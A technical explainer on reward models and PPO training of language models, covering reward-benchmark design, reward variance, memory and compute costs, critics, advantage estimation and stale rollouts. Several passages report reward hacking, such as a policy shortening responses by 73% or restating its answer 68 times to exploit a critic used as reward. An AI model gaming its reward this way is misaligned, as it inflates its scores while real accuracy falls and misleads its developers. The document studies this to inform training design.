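| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the first design. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-rewritten ones 407, so a reward model can often tell them apart by length, without checking the mathematics. The best design counts a success only if a correct answer scores above all three incorrect ones. The slides for Wen and colleagues' paper similarly recommend spending a fixed budget on more responses per prompt rather than on more prompts.

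The test design that best predicts γ may not best predict the results of training. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ. For PPO results, its r² was only 0.74, while another design's exceeded 0.83. With 14 reward models and 16 designs, chance could explain some of the differences among the top designs. It is also unclear how well the results apply to tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

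#### Accurate but slow to teach

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy badly. Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of four answers, which the reward model scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The reward model gives 5 to an excellent answer that the policy almost never writes. Its accuracy is perfect, but the four common answers have advantages of at most 0.015 in either direction, so the policy barely changes.

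*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. To achieve a given improvement, policy-gradient training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores across the starting policy's responses. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The variance depends on what the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking, which is another reason why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

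The main experiment used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models on a common scale. One was perfectly accurate, but its scores differed little, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these less accurate models worked better than training on the gold reward itself.

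Higher reward variance also makes the policy exploit the reward model's errors faster, so it does not prevent exploitation. With longer training, gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward. After one pass through the data, the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the improvement in gold reward, compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

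The source of the test responses also matters. The reward model trained only on an existing dataset scored 76% on pairs from that dataset but 59% on the policy's own responses. The one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63% on the dataset pairs and 66% on the policy's responses. A benchmark made from other models' responses would have ranked the first model higher, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models like it trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

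Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose a way to compare candidates on the policy's own responses without training. Developers sample responses from the starting policy and give each one a candidate score r and a gold score g. The best policy under a KL penalty would reweight the samples by exp(r/β), so the predicted gold gain is

Σ g · exp(r/β) / Σ exp(r/β) − average g.

If three responses have gold scores of 1, 2 and 0 and a candidate reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3, the method predicts that the average gold score will fall by 0.42 when β is 1, because most of the weight goes to the worst response. The estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but they needed more when β was small, which is when over-optimisation is most likely. The method still requires a trusted gold score. It also can't detect errors on responses too rare to appear in the sample, even though the policy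 may learn to produce them later in training.

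## Why does PPO need so much memory?

A PPO run keeps up to four language models in memory at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. The reward model and the reference model are frozen, so the run needs only their weights. PPO trains the policy and the critic, and training a model takes about eight times as much memory as running it. With four models of equal size, PPO needs more than twice the memory of supervised fine-tuning, and the critic accounts for most of the extra.

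### One PPO step

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HetRL*, break a PPO step into six tasks for the four models. With the calculation of advantages added, the order is:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, one token at a time.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and returns a score.
3. The reference model reads the same responses and supplies a log-probability for every token. Comparing these with the policy's own log-probabilities gives the KL penalty.
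4. The critic reads the responses too and predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come.
5. The training code combines the rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token.
6. The code updates the policy, making tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
7. The code updates the critic so that its predictions come closer to the rewards that followed.

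The next step starts with new responses from the updated policy. The reward model stays frozen because it defines the goal. The critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, but it has to keep training because it predicts how much reward the current policy will earn, which changes as the policy learns. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason PPO updates the critic after every batch.

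#### Advantages

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let V_t be the critic's prediction just before token t, and r_t the reward at that token. In RLHF, r_t is usually just the KL penalty, with the reward model's score added at the last token. GAE first measures how much each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_(t+1) − V_t.

It then adds up the changes from that token onwards, giving later ones less weight:

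A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training usually sets γ to 1. The other parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 before the second and 0.8 before the third.

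| λ | Advantage of token 1 | Advantage of token 2 | Advantage of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With λ at 0, the first token gets a negative advantage because the critic's prediction fell after it. This estimate has little noise, but it is wrong whenever the critic's predictions are wrong. With λ at 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. The critic's errors matter much less, but each advantage is noisier because it depends on all the randomly sampled tokens that follow.

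In long responses, the advantage estimates rely heavily on the critic even when λ is only slightly below 1. With λ at 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.6%. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes setting λ to 1 as standard for reasoning tasks, where the only reward comes at the end of a long response.

Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, found that this made PPO much more stable. But once the reward-model score stopped rising, rescaling kept the updates as large as before while their direction became chaotic, and the policy slowly got worse.

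#### The clipped update

PPO often makes several updates from one batch, so the policy gradually moves away from the version that wrote the responses. For each token, the code computes the ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t),

where π_old is the policy at the start of the step. It then maximises the average of

min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t).

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token's probability starts at 10%, the objective stops increasing once that probability rises above 12% when the advantage is positive, or falls below 8% when it is negative.

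Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped from 10% to 5%, its ratio is 0.5. Clipping alone would fix the ratio at 0.8, and training would no longer push the probability back up. The minimum keeps the unclipped value, so training still raises it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

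The old policy doesn't require a fifth model, because the code only needs its log-probabilities for the tokens in the batch.

### Where the memory goes

Most large models train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each and are fast to process. But a single update to a weight is often so small that 16-bit rounding would erase it, so the optimiser also keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. The usual optimiser, Adam, stores two more 32-bit numbers for every parameter. *ZeRO* (2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same breakdown as the one below.

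| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradients (32-bit) | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradients (32-bit) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Some training code keeps the gradients in 32 bits as well, which raises the total to 18. A frozen model needs only its working weights, or 2 bytes per parameter. For four models with 7 billion parameters each, these figures give:

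| Model | 16-bit gradients | 32-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 126 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 112 GB | 126 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total for PPO | 252 GB | 280 GB |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 112 GB | 126 GB |

The critic accounts for 44% of the 252 GB. A run with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty needs neither the frozen reward model nor the frozen reference model, so the critic's share rises to half. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore says that methods without a critic free close to half of a run's memory.

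These totals cover only the model state. During generation, the policy also stores two vectors per layer for every token so far, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a typical 7-billion-parameter design with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token. Generating 64 responses at once, each with 1,000 tokens including the prompt, takes 34 GB. (Many newer models share keys and values between parts of a layer, which makes the cache several times smaller.)

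During updates, the training code has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size grows with the number of tokens, the number of layers and the width of the model. The code can save memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest, which takes roughly one more forward pass. The key-value cache used for generation and the activations may not both count towards peak memory, because the run uses them at different times.

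In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimate that PPO needs more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. The ratio would be 2.25 for model state alone.

### Computation per step

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so a full update takes about six. The table applies these figures to four 7-billion-parameter models, with one update per batch.

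| Task | Model | Operations per parameter | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | Policy | 2 | 14 |
| Recompute log-probabilities | Policy | 2 | 14 |
| Supply reference log-probabilities | Reference model | 2 | 14 |
| Score the response | Reward model | 2 | 14 |
| Predict values | Critic | 2 | 14 |
| Update | Policy | 6 | 42 |
| Update | Critic | 6 | 42 |
| Total for PPO | | 22 | 154 |
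| Supervised fine-tuning | | 6 | 42 |

PPO therefore takes 3.7 times as much computation per token as supervised fine-tuning, and the critic accounts for 36% of it. Every extra pass over the same batch adds another 84 billion operations per token. (Training code often recomputes the log-probabilities because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the policy can give slightly different values.)

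Counting operations underestimates how long generation takes. The policy generates a response one token at a time, and for each token the GPU (the processor that runs the model) must read the policy's weights from memory again. Generation is therefore usually limited by memory speed, while the updates are limited by arithmetic speed.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) timed PPO on eight GPUs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and critic, a verifiable reward and no reference model. Generation made up about 11% of the operations but took 181 of the 582 seconds in a typical step. Updating the policy took 160 seconds, and updating the critic took 151.

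### Smaller critics

The critic doesn't have to be as large as the policy. OpenAI trained its largest InstructGPT model, a 175-billion-parameter policy, with a 6-billion-parameter critic. At 16 bytes per parameter, the policy takes 2,800 GB and the critic 96 GB. A critic as large as the policy would have nearly doubled the memory for training.

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) later tested how small a critic can be by training Qwen3 policies on mathematics problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a full-sized critic did. A 1.7-billion-parameter critic worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a 4-billion-parameter critic.

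Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics were enough to train the 14-billion-parameter policy. The code averages their predictions, which helps only if the critics make different mistakes. Both critics start from the same pretrained model, and when they trained on the same responses, their predictions were nearly identical. Liu's team therefore divided the responses to each prompt between the two critics. Adding a third critic brought no comparable gain, but using larger critics did, so the team recommends the largest pair that fits in memory.

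The two smaller critics reduced peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per step compared with a full-sized critic. The full method also ignores tokens on which the two critics closely agree and changes how training encourages variety, so the critics' size alone does not explain its lead over ordinary PPO.

Wang and colleagues' method, SPPO, simplifies the critic's task. The critic takes only the prompt as input and predicts the probability that the policy will solve the problem. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, which is the reward minus that prediction. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, SPPO averaged 58.6% on five mathematics benchmarks using a 1.5-billion-parameter critic and 58.1% using a 7-billion-parameter critic, compared with 56.4% for ordinary PPO. A single prediction per prompt can't show which part of a response went wrong, so this result doesn't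 mean that a small critic can estimate the value of each token as well as a large one.

Both methods saved less memory than the accounts above suggest. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter critic with one of 1.5 billion should cut the model state of the two trained models by 39%, but Wang and colleagues measured a 12.8% fall in peak memory. Using the pair of small critics should cut model state by 38%, but peak memory fell by 20%. Peak memory also includes memory for activations and generation, and the policy uses much of this, so a smaller critic doesn't reduce it.

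Using a critic is also easier to justify when the critic is small. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that a critic is worth its overhead mainly when batches are small.

### Adapters and shared backbones

Adapters, the trainable pairs of thin matrices described earlier, reduce the memory needed to train a model without making the model itself smaller. A rank-128 pair for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 6.25% as many parameters as the matrix. At that ratio, training takes 2 bytes for each frozen parameter and about 1 more for the adapters, compared with 16 bytes per parameter without them. Training the 7-billion-parameter model then takes about 21 GB instead of 112 GB.

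PPO with adapters can still hold four copies of the base network. Santacroce and colleagues noticed that these copies overlap. The reference model is the policy without its adapters, so the code can switch the adapters off when it needs reference log-probabilities. It can get the reward model from the critic in the same way. Together, these changes saved about 20% of memory without reducing performance.

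Hydra-PPO uses one base network for all four models. During supervised fine-tuning, the network learns both to write answers and to score them, through two output layers. It then gets one set of adapters for the policy and another for the critic. The table shows memory per GPU for Llama 7B on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. The figures for full PPO are estimates scaled up from a smaller model, because the 7B run would not fit in memory.

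| Method | Base networks | Responses at once | Model memory | Total memory | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 4 | 1 | 112 GB | 220 GB | – |
| PPO with adapters | 4 | 1 | 53 GB | 68 GB | 18.8 |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 16 GB | 71 GB | 6.5 |
| Hydra-PPO with one set of adapters | 1 | 4 | 14 GB | 68 GB | 5.0 |

Hydra-PPO used the freed memory to process four responses at once, which made it almost three times as fast. Updates took about as long as before, so nearly all the time saved came from generation and scoring.

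Sharing the base network did not reduce quality in the larger model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Hydra-PPO had an expected win rate of 55.5% against the other methods, compared with 50.7% for PPO with separate networks and 48.6% for supervised fine-tuning. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, PPO with separate networks did better, with an expected win rate of 56.6% compared with 52.3% for Hydra-PPO. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that a small network may lack the capacity to both generate responses and evaluate them. Sharing one set of adapters between the policy and the critic saved only 1.6 GB more memory and did worse than supervised fine-tuning at both model sizes.

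The Hydra-PPO experiments didn't include full PPO, so they don't show how much using adapters reduces quality. Hydra-PPO also needs preference pairs for its supervised stage, while ordinary fine-tuning needs only good answers.

Kutalev and Markoff used a similar arrangement with models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. They kept one frozen copy of the fine-tuned model in GPU memory and stored the policy, critic and reward model as adapters and output layers on top of it. At 29 billion parameters, one copy takes 58 GB and four would take 232 GB.

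### Dividing and moving the models

ZeRO divides a trained model's state among several GPUs instead of giving each one a full copy. Each of its three stages divides more of the state than the one before. The table applies the formulas in *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) to four 7-billion-parameter models on eight GPUs, with each GPU still holding both frozen models in full.

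| What the GPUs divide | One trained model, per GPU | All four models, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB | 252 GB |
| Master weights and Adam's averages (stage 1) | 38.5 GB | 105 GB |
| Gradients as well (stage 2) | 26.3 GB | 80.5 GB |
| Working weights as well (stage 3) | 14 GB | 56 GB |

Santacroce and colleagues used stage 1 on eight GPUs, and their estimate of 112 GB for full PPO is close to the 105 GB here. Dividing the frozen models too would reduce the last figure to 31.5 GB. The total across the GPUs would still be 252 GB, because sharding helps a run fit by spreading the memory over more GPUs, not by reducing the total. The later stages also slow training because the GPUs have to exchange more data. In stage 3, each GPU must collect the missing weights from the others for every pass.

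Ordinary computer memory can hold part of the state instead. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the master weights and Adam's averages there, which removes 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter from the GPU. The CPU then has to carry out Adam's updates. To hide the delay, ZeRO-Offload can apply each update one step late, while the GPU works on the next batch.

PPO uses the reward and reference models only between generation and the updates, so engineers can save more memory by moving them off the GPU for the rest of the step or placing them on other machines. Storing them at lower precision also saves memory. At one byte per parameter, a frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes 7 GB.

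The policy is harder to move because generation and training work best when its weights are divided among the GPUs in different ways. HybridFlow, the system behind the open-source library verl, rearranges the weights between the two phases so that the GPUs don't have to hold a second copy. Some newer systems keep a second copy so that one set of GPUs can generate responses while another trains. According to He and colleagues, this speeds up training but lowers accuracy, because some responses come from an outdated policy.

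He's team also used the differences between the models by spreading a run over a mix of older and newer GPUs. Their scheduler assigns each task to suitable hardware, and their system processed on average 3.2 times as much data per second as existing systems on such mixes.

### Reusing the critic as the reward

PPO normally discards the critic at the end of a run, although it has learned to predict which responses will succeed. Li and colleagues propose Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), which freezes the trained critic and continues training the policy with it. RFPO uses the critic's prediction at the last token as the reward and still uses its predictions at earlier tokens as the baseline.

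They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with ordinary PPO and a verifiable reward. After 800 steps, the critic scored a correct response above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. It did this partly by recognising hard problems, and its accuracy fell to about 84% when it ranked attempts at the same problem.

#### What freezing saves

A frozen critic has no gradients, master weights or Adam averages, so its state falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 2. This reduces the total for policy and critic by 44%, from 32 bytes to 18. Freezing the critic also removes its update, which reduces computation outside generation from 16 operations per parameter per token to 10. The reward requires no extra pass, because PPO already runs the critic on every response.

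The time per step fell by 161 seconds, from 582 to 421. Updating the critic had taken 151 of those seconds, and small differences elsewhere account for the rest. Peak reserved memory fell by 29%, from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per GPU. A run of 300 steps took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388.

#### How the policy exploited the critic

A critic used as the reward is a learned reward model and has the weaknesses described earlier. When the responses to a problem were all correct or all incorrect, the critic scored longer ones lower. In an early run that used the critic's raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. The average score rose to 0.70 above the true share of correct answers, while accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points and was down 32 points at step 230.

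Li and colleagues then estimated how the score changed with length, separately for correct and incorrect responses, and subtracted the average effect from the score. With the debiased score, accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO. It then fell to 16.2%, below the policy's starting accuracy of 21.2%. Responses grew by a third, and by the end they stated their answer 68 times on average, up from about twice.

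The final version of RFPO also turns the score into a yes-or-no reward:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here v is the critic's score, b is the length correction and τ is a threshold. Li and colleagues set b and τ using 512 responses with known correctness, and the rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of them. As with the capped rewards described earlier, raising a score already above the threshold earns no extra reward. Three runs of 310 to 378 steps stayed stable, and response length remained within 13% of its starting value.

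At step 300, an RFPO policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks and the ordinary PPO policy averaged 41.8%. The starting policy had already reached 40.0%, so the comparison is a weak test of the new reward. There were also signs of slow exploitation, as the gap between the share of responses that earned the reward and the share that were correct grew from at most one percentage point at the start to about five by step 300.

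#### What the critic cost

Training the critic took 901 GPU-hours, plus 38 for evaluation, and used about 563,000 responses checked by the verifier. RFPO therefore avoids outside rewards only in its second stage. Each 300-step run saves 107 GPU-hours, so nine runs would recover the full 939.

That comparison is unfair to RFPO if the developers needed the first stage anyway, since it also produced the policy that both methods started from. With the first stage counted for both methods, one further run takes 1,220 GPU-hours with RFPO, 8% less than the 1,327 with ordinary PPO. RFPO therefore makes most sense for developers who already have a good critic or plan to reuse one many times.

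The critic can also score an unfinished response. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses in each batch were incomplete, yet RFPO averaged 47.6% on held-out problems, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit, and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens scored higher, at 48.3%, but took 388 GPU-hours, compared with 264 for RFPO. At 1,024 tokens, almost no responses were complete, and the critic's judgements became unreliable. The score of the policy trained under that limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

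Li and colleagues tested RFPO with only one 4-billion-parameter model and only on mathematics, where a verifier could check the critic's calibration. In RLHF, the critic would instead learn to predict a reward model's scores. A policy trained against that critic could exploit the reward model's errors as well as the critic's own.

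## Why does PPO need so many samples?

A PPO run can use hundreds of thousands or even millions of responses, because it trains on each one for only a few updates and learns little from it. "Sample" can mean four different things here, and PPO uses them at very different rates.

| Unit | What PPO does with it |
|---|---|
| Human label | Uses none during the run, because labels train the reward model beforehand |
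| Prompt | Reuses it, with a new response each time |
| Rollout | Uses it for one or a few updates, then discards it |
| Token | Gives it its own advantage, though one score usually covers the whole response |

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes runs of 256,000 rollouts (episodes) on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times. PPO needs many rollouts rather than many distinct prompts, and the compute those rollouts take depends on how many tokens they contain.

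### Rollouts go stale

The policy gradient is an average over responses sampled from the current policy. After an update, the responses already in memory come from a slightly older policy. Training is on-policy if each update uses responses from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that most recent results with language models fall slightly outside the theory because they use responses from older policies.

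In principle, the training code can correct for the difference by weighting each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This weight is the product of the ratios for all the response's tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and if each becomes 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004.

A few responses can then dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the batch. With 99 responses at a weight of 0.5 and one at 50, it is about 4, so about 96% of the batch is wasted. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a sharp drop in this number reliably predicted noisier gradients when training on stale rollouts for maths, reasoning and tool use.

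PPO avoids these huge products by applying each token's ratio separately and clipping it. This corrects for changes in the next token's probability but not in the probability of the text before it. Clipping also limits how much PPO can learn from old data, because tokens that reach the limit stop contributing, which leaves fewer to learn from on each further pass over the batch.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much stale data harms training with a learned reward model. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to evaluate it. In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches of 512 responses, and PPO then made N updates, one on each mini-batch. Every run made 256 updates on about 131,000 responses. When N was 64, a run had four rounds, and the last update in each round used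 responses that were 63 updates old.

The gold win rate was highest at N = 1, almost as high at N = 2, and fell as N grew. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against drift from the starting model, the runs all lay on the same curve. In this small experiment, stale data slowed learning but did not worsen over-optimisation at a given amount of drift.

### One score for a long response

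Even a fresh rollout gives a weak signal. A batch of 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each contains about half a million tokens but only 512 scores. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information per response, however long the response is.

Without a critic, the simplest estimate of the policy gradient multiplies the final reward by a sum with one term per token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe it as unbiased but high in variance. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most

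C · H,

where H is the number of tokens and C is an upper limit on the average squared size of one token's term. The bound grows only linearly because each term averages zero given the text before it, so the cross-products between terms cancel. If the true gradient stays the same size, a response ten times as long may need up to ten times as many rollouts for an equally precise update.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured gradient noise in two simulated control tasks with small networks. The noise scale it reports is roughly the number of rollouts at which the gradient's noise and signal are equally large. When episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in one task and from 144 to 4,032 in the other. Episodes 40 times as long therefore raised the noise scale 41-fold and 28-fold, which is close to what the bound suggests, though these results come from a critic-free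 method and not from language models.

A single decision in a long response is therefore hard to evaluate. Suppose one word choice leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. By the formula used earlier for human comparisons, detecting this difference from final results alone takes about 770 rollouts that pass through that point. PPO doesn't need such certainty for each update because errors partly cancel over many updates, but those updates also require many rollouts.

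A perfect critic would identify the decisive step from a single rollout. If an arithmetic slip reduces the chance of success from 80% to 5%, the critic's prediction falls by 0.75 at the slip. With λ at 0, the advantages of the tokens in the slip would add up to −0.75, while correct steps that didn't change the chance of success would get zero.

### Why the critic is hard to train

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the usual critic made long reasoning worse. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with a verifiable reward, initialising the critic from a reward model and setting λ to 0.95, as is common in RLHF. The responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME problems fell.

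They attribute the early collapse to initialising the critic from the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. As a critic, it predicts more reward as the response gets longer, even if the reasoning is no better. If its prediction rises by 0.001 per token for this reason, then with λ at 0.95 this adds 0.02 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.008 with ten tokens left. PPO then favours early tokens regardless of their content.

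The other problem arises during training, because GAE also supplies the critic's targets. When the critic is trained on a given token, the final reward's weight in the target shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between that token and the reward.

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
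| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions at later tokens. The small weight would do no harm if those predictions were right, but an untrained critic has to learn the values near the end of the response first. Those values, and any errors in them, then spread back to earlier tokens over many updates. The decay doesn't always make training fail, since PPO had worked with the same settings in RLHF, where responses are usually shorter.

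#### Pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic before policy training begins. The fixed policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their actual final rewards. This requires extra rollouts, and more pretraining isn't always better. After the same amount of policy training, AIME accuracy was 21% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30% with 100 and 25% with 150.

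VC-PPO also uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full weight. The policy's advantages use a smaller λ, because noise harms a policy gradient more than it harms a critic fitted to many examples. AIME accuracy was 41.3% with the policy's λ at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but 29.4% at 1. Ordinary PPO reached 5.6%.

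Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l).

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The final reward has a weight of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at the first token of either response, so the policy depends almost entirely on the critic there. Relying on the critic this much is reasonable only because the critic now learns from undiminished rewards.

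The table shows AIME 2024 scores for the full method and for versions with one component removed, all with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a verifiable reward.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
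| Without extra supervised training on correct responses | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Full method | 60 |

The changes to how the critic learns mattered most. The last component in the list is how to divide a fixed total of 8,192 rollouts per batch among prompts. Sampling sixteen responses to each of 512 prompts worked better than sampling one response to each of 8,192, probably because right and wrong answers to the same problem contrast more clearly.

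#### Ranking partial answers

A critic can predict final rewards well and still be poor at judging individual steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested critics from carefully tuned PPO runs on maths problems, again with a verifiable reward. Their predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards, which would normally suggest that the critics were well trained.

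To find the true value of a partial answer, the researchers had the policy complete it 256 times and counted the successes. They then took five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the best one. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the critic did little better than chance (one in five) for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of the reasoning, where responses differed more from one another.

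The two results are compatible if the critic mostly learned which problems were easy, as the critic in Li and colleagues' experiments partly did. Ranking steps within one problem is harder. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so some of the five steps must have been nearly tied. Ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because a simpler method ranked the same steps accurately.

That method, VinePPO, replaces the critic by completing the response several times from each reasoning step, nine by default, and using the average reward as the step's value. A ten-step answer therefore needs about 90 extra completions, which PPO's updates don't use directly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in two-thirds of the time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model,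 iterations took up to five times as long, but VinePPO needed a third of the time overall. Generating more rollouts per update can take less time than running more updates with a poor critic, at least when responses are short enough to complete many times.

All these tests of critics used maths problems with verifiable rewards. With a learned reward model, the critic would predict a graded score, often for a shorter response, and might do better or worse.

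### Run sizes and generation time

Run sizes vary widely. Where a source doesn't give a total, the figure in the table is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size, which assumes that the run used each rollout once. The table includes SAO, a coding and maths method from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Run | Reward | Calculation | Rollouts |
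|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Learned | Reported total | 256,000 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, summaries (2024) | Learned | 256 × 512 | 131,000 |
| *VAPO*, maths (2025) | Verifiable | 5,000 × 512 | 2.6 million |
| *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, terminal tasks (2026) | Verifiable | 200 × 128 to 2,048 | 26,000 to 410,000 |
| SAO (2026) | Verifiable | About 1,000 × 128 | About 128,000 |

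VAPO used ten times as many rollouts as InstructGPT. The 2026 agent runs used fewer rollouts, but each could be very long because an agent alternates between writing and using tools. The terminal tasks allowed 65,536 tokens per rollout and SAO allowed 128,000, so SAO's run could have contained up to 16 billion tokens.

Generating those tokens one at a time takes much of the running time. It took 31% of each PPO step in the timings given earlier from Li and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths. The share is larger for agents. Generation accounted for about 80% of the estimated GPU-hours in the terminal runs without a critic. *PEARL* (2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on real software problems, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training.

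### Asynchronous training

Synchronous training updates the model only after the whole batch of responses is ready. If 127 of 128 responses finish in two minutes and the last takes ten, most of the hardware is idle for eight minutes. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by running generation and updates at the same time on separate GPUs, but some rollouts then come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated.

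Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a small delay can do almost no harm in RLHF. Asynchronous training matched the final quality of synchronous training and was about 25% faster for a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser and about 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. On school maths, asynchronous training of a 1-billion-parameter model matched synchronous accuracy and was about 70% faster.

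PPO did best on fresh responses but lost much of its quality on old ones. Online DPO, which has the reward model rank two new responses and trains on the pair, performed better on very stale data. Staleness also hurt larger policies less, but using a larger reward model did not reduce its effect.

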